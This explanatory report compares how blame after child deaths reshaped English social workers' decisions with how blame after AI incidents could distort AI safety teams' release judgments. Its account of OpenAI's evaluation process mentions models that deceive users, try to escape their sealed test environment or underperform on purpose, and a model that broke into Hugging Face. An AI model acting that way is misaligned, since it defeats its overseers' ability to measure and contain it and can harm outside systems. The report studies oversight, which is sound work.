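# How blame after AI incidents could distort the judgments of safety teams

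## How child-protection decisions and AI release decisions are made

Child protection is the work public authorities do to find children at risk of abuse or neglect and keep them safe. In England, most of it falls to social workers in local councils, who visit families, assess what they see and decide, or advise others, whether to step in. Companies that build advanced AI models now employ safety teams to do a roughly similar job. These teams test a new model for danger and advise on whether the company should train it further, use it or release it. Some team members work for outside organizations that the company gives access to its models. Team members who run the tests and interpret the results are called evaluators.

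Child-protection social workers and AI safety teams both have to judge in advance, on partial evidence, whether something will do serious harm, and both can expect to be blamed if they judge wrongly. After several killings of children whom social workers already knew, English newspapers, politicians and public inquiries blamed the workers, and decisions about other families changed. AI companies had a series of public incidents in 2025 and 2026. Whether blame for those incidents could distort safety teams' judgment in a similar way depends a good deal on who decides what, and when, in each setting.

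### One family, from referral to court

Suppose a nursery in an English town reports unexplained bruises on a four-year-old to the council's children's services department. A social worker and a manager there decide what to do with the report, which councils call a referral. Their options include closing it and offering the family help under section 17 of the Children Act 1989, which gives councils a general duty toward children "in need". The Act was an attempt to make such help the main part of the work and to keep police-style investigation to a minimum, as Parton and Williams (2017) recount in *The contemporary refocusing of children's services in England*.

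A council must open an enquiry under section 47 of the Act once it has reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. Social workers lead the enquiry, usually after talking to the police and health staff. They see the child, question the parents and ask the doctor and the nursery what they know. In *The Munro Review of Child Protection*, commissioned by the government, Munro (2011) warned that the signs of abuse and neglect are often ambiguous. A bruise from a fall, for example, can look much like a bruise from being hit.

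If the worry proves justified, the council calls a child protection conference, a meeting of the professionals who know the family, normally with the parents present. The conference decides whether the child needs a protection plan. Under most plans, the child stays at home. The plan sets out what has to change, and a social worker keeps visiting to check whether it does.

When a plan fails, or the danger looks too great for one, the council can make a care application: a request to a court, under section 31 of the Act, for an order placing the child in the council's care or under its supervision. Managers decide whether to apply, with advice from the council's lawyers. They cannot grant the order themselves. A family court does that, and only if it finds that the child is suffering or likely to suffer significant harm, and that the cause is the care the child gets at home or the fact that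 the child is beyond the parents' control. Even then the court has to put the child's welfare first, and it can refuse. (In an emergency the police or a court can move a child within hours, but only for a short time.)

A social worker needs a judge's approval to remove a child permanently, but the department can decide on its own to leave the child at home. A manager can close a report of bruises the day it arrives, without a court ever reviewing it.

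### One model, from first tests to release

AI companies mostly write their own rules. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on the same idea. Google DeepMind calls its version the Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's is the easiest to follow because the company names who decides at each step and because one of its models, Astra, went through those steps in 2026.

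Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open a new route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, is broader and includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

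OpenAI's evaluators begin with automated tests that have pass marks set in advance. They try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could, by testing a version that hardly ever refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available tools. OpenAI still treats the result of any one round as a lower bound on what the model can do, since somebody may later find a way to get more out of it. If doubt remains, the evaluators can run what the company calls deep dives, such as attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outsiders.

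Those tests measure what a model can do, while behavior tests examine what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users, ignores instructions or tries to get out of the sealed environment that holds it. Evaluators put the model in situations that tempt it to misbehave and watch what it does. But a model may act differently under test, as a parent may when the social worker visits. If a model underperforms on purpose, OpenAI's approach is to find a testing method that overcomes the problem or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true ability. The checks also vary by stage. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company keeps a model in a sealed environment during research. Once staff use the model, the company tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) and monitors it closely. It adds protections against misuse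 when the public gets access.

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, receives the evaluators' findings in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold or that it has not, or it can ask for a deeper investigation. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report that covers how the harm could occur, the defenses against each possibility, how well those defenses work, the remaining risk, and any notable limitations of the information. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the defenses, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones.

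The group can only make recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, decides whether to train, deploy or release the model and accepts whatever risk remains. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, appoints its chair and may decide without the group. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The status of the people who do the testing is also disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company insists that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

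At a major release, OpenAI publishes what it tested, what it found and why it decided to go ahead, with some redactions. It also commits to documenting its justification for accepting the risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This documentation is sensible to ask for, but it also means that an investigator can later compare the reasoning with the outcome.

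In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, which it had not yet released, might be Critical for cybersecurity. Its framework required it to halt further development of a model at that level until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI paused work on Astra and said it was rewriting the framework, which in its view no longer fitted the systems it was building, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI described a two-week pause in one stage of training for models meant for release, and said that its largest planned training run of that type was still on hold. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model came near the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. On September 1, after further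 tests, OpenAI confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had put a model at that level, and it released Astra in November. A finding that a model is dangerous therefore changes the safeguards the company must have in place, but an executive still has to decide whether they are good enough for release.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still listed as the current policy on December 2, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace. It now publishes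 Risk Reports, in which it explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

These reports are full of graded judgments. One headline claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (a model with bad aims that nobody has detected) is "very unlikely". The company words the conclusions of the four supporting arguments more weakly, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". This can be sound, since several weak and fairly independent lines of evidence can add up to a strong one. But somebody has to choose the wording, and a person worried about how it will read in two years might choose differently.

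The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy gave final sign-off jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of the policy. Since April 2026 Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with a say in who sits on the company's board, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The most visible decision against release so far came from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote on November 30, 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

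Outside assessors have recently gained more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organizations that will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. This report counts them as part of the safety team, though OpenAI cannot dismiss their staff.

### Misses, false alarms and who answers for them

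The two possible errors in such a judgment are a miss, which is judging a dangerous case to be safe, and a false alarm, which is judging a safe case to be dangerous.

In child protection, a miss can be a referral closed on a child who is later injured, but most misses never reach a social worker. Parton and Williams cite a general estimate that maltreatment is around ten times as common as the cases referred to official agencies. A false alarm can be as mild as a few weeks of suspicion for a family that did nothing wrong, or as serious as a child losing a home that was good enough. False alarms also take up staff time. Government research in 1995 concluded that social workers were devoting far too much time to establishing whether a child had been injured, and by whom, instead of providing longer-term help.

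One example of an AI miss is the model that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to the company's chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. False alarms are harder to identify. One would be a harmless model that a company delays for months or restricts so heavily that it is useless to honest customers. OpenAI knowingly accepts some false alarms. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule the possibility out. The extra protection costs money. Constantin reported that the monitoring OpenAI now requires on its most capable training runs adds about 20 percent to the computing needed. If the model was safe all along, the company got only reassurance for that expense.

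With the same evidence, nobody can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. A social worker who refers more families to the conference will catch more dangerous homes but also trouble more innocent ones. That social worker has lowered the decision threshold, the probability of harm above which a person intervenes or says no. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but people have to decide with the evidence they have on the day. Munro listed a common belief that the uncertainty in child protection "can be eradicated" among the forces that had shaped the English system. People who believe this will see every missed case of harm as somebody's mistake.

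To blame a person or body is to hold them at fault for a bad outcome, in a way that harms their reputation, job or liberty. *The Sun* did this when it petitioned for sackings after the death of Peter Connelly, the toddler whom the press called Baby P. Accountability is the broader and more ordinary duty to explain and justify one's decisions to someone who can respond with consequences. A social worker under cross-examination in a care case is accountable even if every decision was right and the child is fine. OpenAI's advisory group is accountable in a small way whenever the company documents its reasoning, since employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of what the group recommended. In practice, accountability and blame overlap, because the person listening to the explanation may already know how things turned out.

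Blame could distort a safety team's work in at least three ways. The first is excessive caution, where an evaluator who fears missing a danger rejects a release or keeps asking for more tests when the probability of harm is too low to justify it, given the stakes. This would slow releases. The second is overconfidence, where an evaluator gives a firmer yes or no than the tests support because a firm answer looks easier to defend. The third is hidden uncertainty, where an evaluator leaves doubts out of the record or the advice, perhaps because written doubts could later be used as proof that the company knew of the risk. Omitting doubts could speed up a release.

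There seems to be no published study of whether AI evaluators' thresholds, confidence or candor change after an incident, or after a colleague takes the blame for one. The case therefore rests on inference from child protection, experiments and other professions. How far to trust it depends on how similar those settings are to AI evaluation, and in some respects they are not very similar.

### Where the comparison strains

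Councils deal with a steady stream of families, so a shift in how social workers treat them shows up in national counts. A leading AI company makes only a handful of major releases a year. Each one is public, a small group of people worked on it, and there is no long run of ordinary good decisions to weigh against a bad one. Blame should therefore have a stronger effect on each decision, because it is easy to see whom to blame. But with so few releases, that effect is very hard to detect. If a company takes two months longer to release its next model after a scandal, the cause could be fear of blame, or the model could be more dangerous.

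Financial incentives also differ. A council earns nothing by leaving a child at home, but care is expensive and budgets are tight, so it has some financial reason not to apply to take the child into care. An AI company loses revenue with every week of delay, and its rivals gain. Commercial pressure shows in OpenAI's framework, where the advisory group undertakes to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This pressure should weaken any drift toward caution, since an evaluator who delays a launch needlessly will hear complaints from colleagues long before any inquiry. It probably strengthens the tendencies to approve overconfidently and hide doubts, because fear of blame and business interests can both encourage them, leaving nobody at the company with much reason to object.

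Evaluators and advisory groups do not make the final decision. The chief executive does, and should answer for it. This weakens the effect of blame on advice to stop a release, but it is doubtful that it does the same for advice to go ahead. Social workers are in a similar position. They cannot remove a child without a court, but they can close a case on their own, so a missed case of abuse is often their responsibility in a way that a removal is not. At OpenAI, the nearest equivalent to closing a case is a finding that the model has not crossed a threshold, after which the advisory group may recommend no further action. The chief executive still decides, but has little to go on except that finding. An evaluator who signs off on it is about as exposed to blame as the manager who closed the file on the bruises, while one who writes a warning is much safer, whether or not anybody acts on it.

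A missed case of abuse can kill a child, while the harms in OpenAI's framework begin at thousands of deaths, and a flaw in a popular model can reach millions of users before anyone notices. Greater harm should bring more anger, more lawsuits and more political interest, which strengthens the effect of blame on judgment. But the effect on an individual evaluator grows less than the number of deaths would suggest, because the executive who approved the release, the engineers who built the safeguards and the criminal who typed the request would share the blame for a cyberattack. Blame for a child's death falls more directly on the social worker, whose name is on the case file.

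The last difference is that AI evaluators get less feedback when they are too cautious, so blame should have a stronger effect on their caution. In both settings, misses become obvious but false alarms mostly don't, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. A parent who believes the council is wrong can, however, fight the application in court, with a lawyer, and sometimes wins. Nobody argues at a hearing for the release of a model that stays on the company's servers, and the customers it would have helped don't know it exists. An evaluator who became too cautious after a scandal could go on that way for years without seeing a case that proves it. The best available correction may come when a competitor releases a model of similar ability and nothing terrible happens. OpenAI already considers rivals' releases when it assesses baseline risk. Even a harmless release is weak evidence,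 though, since the rival may have had better safeguards or better luck.

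## How a bad outcome turns into blame for the people who decided

A safety team can miss a harm through poor judgment, or it can correctly judge that a risk is small and see the harm happen anyway. An investigator who arrives afterward will find it hard to tell which happened, partly because a single incident is weak evidence of whether the team's estimate of the risk was right.

### Three hundred sound decisions

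Suppose a council team assesses 300 families and correctly judges that each has a 1 percent chance of seriously harming a child in the next year. The team leaves all the children at home. The alternative is to break up 300 families to prevent about three serious harms, and children can also come to harm in care.

Each family has a 0.99 chance of getting through the year safely. If the risks are independent, the chance that all 300 families do so is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, which leaves about a 95 percent chance of at least one serious harm. A team should therefore expect a serious harm even if it judged every family correctly. Munro made this point without the numbers in 2010, in the first part of her government review, where she warned that a child can die even when professionals have done good work.

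An inquiry then examines the file of the one family in which a child was hurt. That file will contain warning signs, because a family without any would probably never have come to the team's attention. It might record a bruise that the mother explained, a missed appointment and a worried note from a teacher. Many of the other 299 files contain similar notes, although no child was hurt in those families, but nobody has a reason to read them. The inquiry will probably conclude that the social worker failed to act on the warning signs and that a competent one would have removed the child.

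Yet a single harmed child is very weak evidence of whether the team was careful. A careless team that left children in homes with twice the risk would have a 99.8 percent chance of at least one serious harm, compared with 95 percent for the good team. To tell the two apart, an inquiry would have to count the harms across all the families, probably over several years, and read the files of some cases that ended well.

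The same calculation applies to AI releases. If 12 companies each release five models a year, they will make 300 releases in five years. If each release has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious incident, there is a 95 percent chance of at least one incident, even if evaluators estimate the risk of each release perfectly. Real releases are less independent than this calculation assumes, because companies build similar models and copy each other's safeguards. If the possible harm were thousands of deaths, 1 percent would be far too high a risk to accept, so an inquiry could fairly fault the decision to release even though the estimate was correct. But for smaller harms, an investigator could easily mistake bad luck for bad evaluation.

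### What knowing the outcome does to a judge

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once you know an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave about 370 students at two Israeli universities short accounts of real events they were unlikely to know, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible endings for each. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a last sentence saying how things had ended, and for three of those groups the ending was false. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, based on the facts in the account.

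Students who had read no ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57 percent. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and in every one the students who had read an ending rated it as more likely than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending also affected which facts students thought mattered. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won treated this as important, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it much less weight. A bruise in a case file could come to seem more important in the same way.

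People seem unable to correct for this even when they try. Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending, and knowing it still raised their estimates for that ending by 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students guessed how others who did not know the ending had answered, and those who knew it guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. An inquiry does something close to this when it asks what a social worker should have seen.

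Hindsight bias is real but not enormous, and alone it probably does not turn a reasonable decision into a scandal. On average, learning the ending roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If that held for the 300 families, someone reading the file would put the risk at about 2 percent instead of 1, which nobody would call obvious. The effect was larger for less likely endings, but the least likely one Fischhoff tested started at about 6 percent, so his results do not show how large the effect would be at 1 percent.

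Later evidence is mixed. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small overall correlation of 0.17. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a fairly large average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found a difference of only 0.12, with no significant difference in the main tests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists another failure from 2024. Like Seda and colleagues' study, that one looked at depressive symptoms, and its result is worded almost identically, so the two failures may rest on the same data. Fischhoff's experiments and the attempts to repeat them used neutral stories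 about strangers. The bias could well be stronger when a child has died, but those experiments did not test that.

Outcome bias is a separate problem: people rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, and they can do this even when they know exactly what the risk was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart trouble. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but had still given higher ratings to decisions that turned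 out well.

The original sample was tiny, but this finding has held up better than Fischhoff's. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart case to 692 people online. Each person saw only one ending, as people conducting an inquiry do. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a very large gap. When the patient made the choice himself, the score fell less, from 1.76 to 0.90. After a death, people judged a professional who had risked somebody else's life more harshly than a patient who had taken the same risk for himself, but after a success they rated the two decisions about equally.

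Most of these participants, unlike Baron and Hershey's students, thought that outcomes should count. The public may therefore not forgive a sound decision even after someone explains the odds. Still, rating a decision as poor is not quite the same as blaming the person who made it. Contrary to what one might expect, participants held the decision maker slightly less responsible after a death than after a success. Every participant was also told the outcome, so it is unclear whether the death lowered the rating or the survival raised it.

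### From Maria Colwell to Victoria Climbié

Before the 1970s, English social workers did not face a public outcry when a parent killed a child. People accepted that nobody could be sure which children were in danger. In *Improving practice*, Munro (2005) dates the change to 1973, when Maria Colwell's stepfather killed her after the council had returned her to her mother from foster care. According to Munro, the inquiry's 1974 report found faults in the whole system, in which child abuse was not then a prominent concern. Local agencies then had to set up Area Review Committees to coordinate their work, and the government issued seven pages of guidance, its first on the subject.

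Jasmine Beckford's stepfather killed her in London in 1984, when she was four. Brent council had taken her into care and then let her go home. The inquiry into her death, chaired by the barrister Louis Blom-Cooper, reported in 1985 and was much harder on individuals. It called the death predictable and preventable, and it faulted the social workers for treating the parents, rather than Jasmine, as their clients.

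Two years later, professionals in Cleveland, in the north of England, made the opposite error. They took large numbers of children from their families on suspicion of sexual abuse, in many cases unnecessarily. The Cleveland inquiry criticized them in 1988, and its findings informed the first edition of *Working Together*, the government's child protection guidance. That edition also set up a national system in which each area would review its own serious cases. After Cleveland, there was strong pressure to remove fewer children by mistake, but Munro notes that the public never accepted that this would mean missing more children in danger.

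Victoria Climbié's parents in the Ivory Coast entrusted her, at seven, to a great-aunt who promised a better life in Europe. She died within a year of arriving in London, after months of beatings and neglect. Four social services departments, two police child protection teams and two housing departments had known about her, and hospitals had admitted her twice on suspicion of abuse. Lord Laming's inquiry concluded in 2003 that those responsible for her care had "adopted poor practice standards". He put much of the blame on senior managers, but his inquiry also held the main social worker responsible for her own incompetence.

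She had never handled an abuse investigation before. She had 19 families, seven more than the staff handbook allowed, and in 211 days she received thirty minutes of supervision, from a manager who was developing a serious psychotic illness. The inquiry acknowledged all this, but her employer still sacked her, and her name went onto an official list of people unsuitable to work with children. The government then published a new policy, *Every Child Matters*, and gave the boards that coordinate local child protection a basis in law.

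### Where the investigators stop

Investigators tracing the causes of a death can always ask "why?" again, so they have to stop somewhere. Munro cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that investigators stop when they have a fix, when time or money runs out or, most often, when they reach something familiar and abnormal that seems to explain the accident. Human error fits that description well. In Munro's study of British inquiries into child abuse deaths, 75 percent of the inquiries concluded that professional error had contributed significantly. The figures for anesthesia accidents and plane crashes were similar.

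The Climbié inquiry criticized the social worker for not asking for a clean copy of a smudged hospital fax. She later explained that all nineteen pages were badly smudged, but that she had managed to read the covering letter, which wrongly stated that the doctors had no child protection concerns. To someone with too many cases, chasing a better copy must have seemed a poor use of time.

Munro wants inquiries to start with the error and ask why it made sense at the time, as engineers learned to do. When the reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partially melted down in 1979, a presidential commission put most of the blame on the operators, who had misread the signals. A later review pointed out that the control room had more than 600 alarm lights. Engineers had installed them all to make the plant safer, but so many flashed at once that hardly anyone could have worked out what they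 meant.

By Munro's account, English officials also responded to errors by punishing the people at fault, giving everyone else more detailed instructions and checking more closely that staff followed them. The guidance grew from seven pages in 1974 to 390 by 2010, with another 424 pages of supplementary guidance. Research that Munro cites found that the share of social workers' time spent with families fell from 30 to 11 percent as the paperwork grew. The chairman of the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, complained to the Climbié inquiry that social workers were sticking too rigidly to deadlines and holding conferences before they had all the facts. The same year, the Commission published league tables that rated councils on how well they met those deadlines.

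This might be justified if it had made children much safer. Munro found no dramatic improvement, though she admits that the statistics are hard to interpret, since a rise in children in care could be good or bad news. Mills, in *Focus on what went wrong isn’t making child protection safer* (2026), goes further, saying there is no evidence that all these inquiries and reviews have made any child safer. That may be true, but such evidence would be very hard to get even if the reviews worked, because killings are rare and we can't observe what would have happened in England without inquiries. Mills is more convincing on Laming's remark that staff needed only to do "the simple things properly". As Mills observes, this amounts to saying that they got it wrong because they did not do what they should have done.

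Reviewers have continued to explain failures this way. Dickens, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Re-envisaging professional curiosity and challenge*, studied reviews of recent serious cases and found that in many of them the reviewers attributed the failure to a lack of "professional curiosity" without asking what had made it hard for staff to be curious. People investigating a harmful AI model could just as easily blame an evaluator for not running one more test, without asking how many days the company had allowed for testing.

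### The "rule of optimism"

Since the 1980s, inquiries have also been able to explain missed warning signs by saying that social workers think too well of parents. The phrase "rule of optimism" comes from a 1983 book by the sociologist Robert Dingwall and colleagues, who used it to describe how institutions work. The law and public opinion expect the state to respect family life, so staff have to give parents the benefit of the doubt until the evidence against them is strong. Many later reviewers used the phrase to mean that individual workers were naive. Leigh, the director of social work at Lancaster University, recounts Dingwall's complaint that it became a tool for blaming them. Calling workers naive implies that the remedy is to replace or retrain them. But if society has asked them to presume in parents' favor, it should expect that presumption to be wrong in some cases.

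Optimism bias does seem to exist. Munro cites a study of serious cases from 2005 to 2007 in which many practitioners were reluctant to judge a parent negatively. Some worked in drug or mental health services and wanted to give their disadvantaged clients credit for their progress. Munro thinks a good supervisor can help the worker notice this and think again. England's national review panel later found "optimism bias" in 32 percent of the 538 rapid reviews it read. But agencies write those reviews after something has gone badly wrong. To tell whether the optimism was a mistake, we would also need to know how often equally hopeful decisions turn out well.

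Leigh disputes one of the panel's examples. A psychologist had assessed a mother negatively, but a later assessment was positive, and the council accepted it and let her baby go home. Her third child also went home, and she killed that baby at eight months old. The panel thought professionals had dismissed overwhelming evidence because of an over-optimistic wish to keep the family together. Leigh thinks they followed the most recent expert advice, and doubts that anyone would have questioned the decision if the baby had lived.

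Leigh is probably right about that, and it is a good example of outcome bias. But her point does not entirely clear the professionals, because two contradictory assessments are a reason to find out which one is wrong, and Leigh does not say whether anyone tried. The panel did not look at cases where negative assessments led to other parents losing their children, but Leigh also points out that if positive assessments are unreliable, those negative ones may be too.

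### When the blame is deserved

Some criticized workers did do their jobs badly. Munro, who had read every inquiry report since 1973, wrote that the practice in the Climbié case was "outstandingly worse than any other". Nobody from any of the agencies had a substantial conversation with Victoria in eleven months. She did not go to school, spoke no English when she arrived and lived in a hostel for the homeless, so she plainly needed help whether or not anyone was hitting her. Hers was not one of the 300 well-judged cases with a 1 percent risk. Munro also grants that the social worker "could not be bothered" to find out what was in the smudged fax.

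A bad outcome can also be fair evidence of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey had told their students everything the physician knew, so the outcome added no information about the decision, and judging the decision by it was a bias. Investigators usually start out knowing much less than the people they are investigating, some of whom have good reasons to hide what they knew. They can therefore sensibly treat a death as a reason to look for mistakes. They make an error if they establish what the worker knew and still use the death to judge whether the decision was reasonable.

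The systems approach can also make it hard to hold anyone responsible, including the managers who set the workload, if every error is explained by somebody's workload or training. Munro accepts that doctors and social workers must still answer for malpractice. She also thinks it quite reasonable for the public to ask whether anyone besides the killer was to blame. Relatives deserve to know what the authorities knew and what they did about it, and an agency that has failed badly may not volunteer that information.

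An inquiry can explain a bad outcome without finding a culprit. When Liam Johnson died in London in the 1980s, his member of Parliament demanded a public inquiry, arguing that the death proved something had gone very wrong. The inquiry reported in 1989 that nobody could have predicted the death and that no professional deserved blame.

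## What social workers did differently after publicised child deaths

Peter Connelly died in August 2007, but most people in England first heard of his death fifteen months later, during one week in November 2008. That gap makes his case unusually useful for separating the effect of the death from the effect of the publicity. Any change in how social workers treated other families should have appeared in late 2007 if the death itself caused it, and a year later if the publicity did.

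### The campaign over Baby P

Peter was 17 months old when he died and had more than 50 injuries. Social workers, doctors and police officers had seen him 60 times in eight months, according to *Baby P*, a long feature in the social work trade magazine *Community Care*. He was on a child protection plan and lived in Haringey, the north London borough already notorious for its part in the Victoria Climbié case. He once spent five weeks with a friend of his mother, although the council had found him a foster home, according to Gillen's *How the Public Law Outline is affecting care cases*.

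A court convicted Peter Connelly's mother, her boyfriend and the boyfriend's brother of causing or allowing his death. The trial ended on November 11, 2008, and the legal blogger Obiter J (2011) describes a "media hue and cry" afterward in *Sharon Shoesmith wins her appeal*. *The Sun* called for everyone involved at Haringey to be sacked, and 1.4 million people signed its petition. Gillie Christou, who had managed the social worker on the case, came across a copy of the petition on a shop counter. David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, presented the death as a failure of the Labour government.

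Within a month Ed Balls, the minister responsible for children, went on live television and ordered the removal of Sharon Shoesmith, Haringey's director of children's services. Balls may have been protecting himself too. Ray Jones, a social work professor who wrote a book about the case, told Community Care that tabloid editors had put Balls under great pressure, warning him that he would be blamed himself if he did not sack her.

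Haringey later dismissed Christou, the social worker Maria Ward and other staff. The profession's regulator found Christou and Ward guilty of misconduct: both had kept poor records, Ward had not visited Peter often enough, and Christou had not supervised Ward enough. The regulator suspended them instead of striking them off, because it thought striking them off would only satisfy "a perceived public demand for blame and punishment". A review published in 2010 concluded that the death could and should have been prevented, and that the health services and police had also performed badly. The social workers and their director therefore deserved some of the blame, but they received nearly all of it.

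Shoesmith took Balls, the council and Ofsted, the government's inspectorate, to court. In May 2011 the Court of Appeal ruled that Balls had acted unlawfully by giving her no chance to put her case, and that her dismissal was also unlawful. The lead judge wrote that she had a right not to be "simply and summarily scapegoated" and that hearing her side would have caused only a modest delay (Daniel Barnett Employment Law, 2011). The judges also said that accountability does not mean that heads must roll, according to Family Law. But they upheld Ofsted's critical report on Haringey as lawful, and they declined to say whether she was blameworthy or should have lost her job, according to the summary in Employment Cases Update's *Shoesmith v Ofsted & Others* (2011).

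### When care applications rose

Cafcass, the public body that represents children in English family courts, counts the care applications that councils make. *The Impact of the Baby Peter Case on Applications for Care Orders* (Macleod, Hart and colleagues, 2010) reports these totals by quarter.

| Quarter | Care applications in England | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Apr–Jun 2007 | 1,582 | |
| Jul–Sep 2007 | 1,630 | Peter dies (August) |
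| Oct–Dec 2007 | 1,471 | |
| Jan–Mar 2008 | 1,552 | |
| Apr–Jun 2008 | 1,148 | New court procedure (April), higher court fees (May) |
| Jul–Sep 2008 | 1,457 | |
| Oct–Dec 2008 | 1,800 | Trial ends and press campaign begins (November) |
| Jan–Mar 2009 | 2,069 | |
| Apr–Jun 2009 | 2,087 | |
| Jul–Sep 2009 | 2,171 | |
| Oct–Dec 2009 | 2,185 | |

Care applications fell by 10 percent in the quarter after Peter died, but rose within days after the trial. Councils made 369 applications on November 10–20, 2008, against 292 on the same days of 2007, a rise of 26 percent, according to The Independent's *'Baby P effect' causes sharp rise in care applications*. Gillen gives a better comparison, because the same court rules and fees applied in both periods. Applications rose by 44 percent, from 453 in the three weeks before the case became public to 652 in the three weeks after.

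The increase in care applications lasted. The Independent's *Sharp rise in care applications after death of Baby P* reported that councils made 739 applications in March 2009, 37.9 percent more than in March 2008. It was the highest monthly figure Cafcass had recorded. The annual total rose from 6,488 in 2008–09 to 8,694 in 2009–10, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell (Cafcass later put the second figure at 8,832). The surge doesn't show in the 2008–09 total because low numbers in spring and summer offset the high numbers in winter.

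It usually takes months to bring a family from first referral to court, so Macleod and colleagues thought that many of the early extra applications probably concerned families whom social workers already knew. Cafcass found the same when it surveyed its guardians, the experienced social workers who represent each child in court. *Three weeks in November... three years on* (Guy, Blessington and Green, 2012) reports that 36 percent of the children in the sample from November 2008 had been receiving council services for more than five years. Social workers must have had much the same evidence about most of these families in October as in November, but in November they decided to go to court.

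The rise was steep in Haringey itself. The council made 40 applications in 2007–08, 73 the next year, 99 the year after and 111 in 2010–11. Its applications nearly tripled while the national total rose by 46 percent. This fits the idea that blame most affects the people who receive it, but some other councils had even steeper rises. Southampton's applications went from 23 to 80. Haringey also had a lot to put right, since an official report had found that it was failing to identify children at immediate risk.

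### Rival explanations for the surge

In April 2008 a new court procedure, the Public Law Outline, required councils to do far more assessment and paperwork before a care case reached a judge. In May the fee for a full case rose from £150 to £4,825. Care applications fell by 26 percent that quarter and began to recover over the summer, before the public had heard of Peter. The surge may have been just a backlog of postponed cases reaching the courts.

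The quarterly figures suggest that a backlog of postponed cases could explain only part of the rise in applications. Councils made an average of 1,559 applications a quarter in 2007–08, then fell short of that rate by a total of 513 over the next two quarters. By the end of March 2009 they had exceeded it by 751, more than enough to clear the backlog even if they had postponed every missing case. Applications kept rising, and by the end of 2009 the excess had reached about 2,500, roughly five times the shortfall.

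London's boroughs had piloted the new procedure in 2007, and their applications did not dip in the spring of 2008. The council-by-council figures that Guy and colleagues published add up to 872 London applications in 2007–08 and 1,162 in 2008–09, a rise of a third, while the total for the rest of England fell slightly. London's rise therefore can't have been a recovery from a spring dip, although the pilot may already have lowered the 2007–08 figure.

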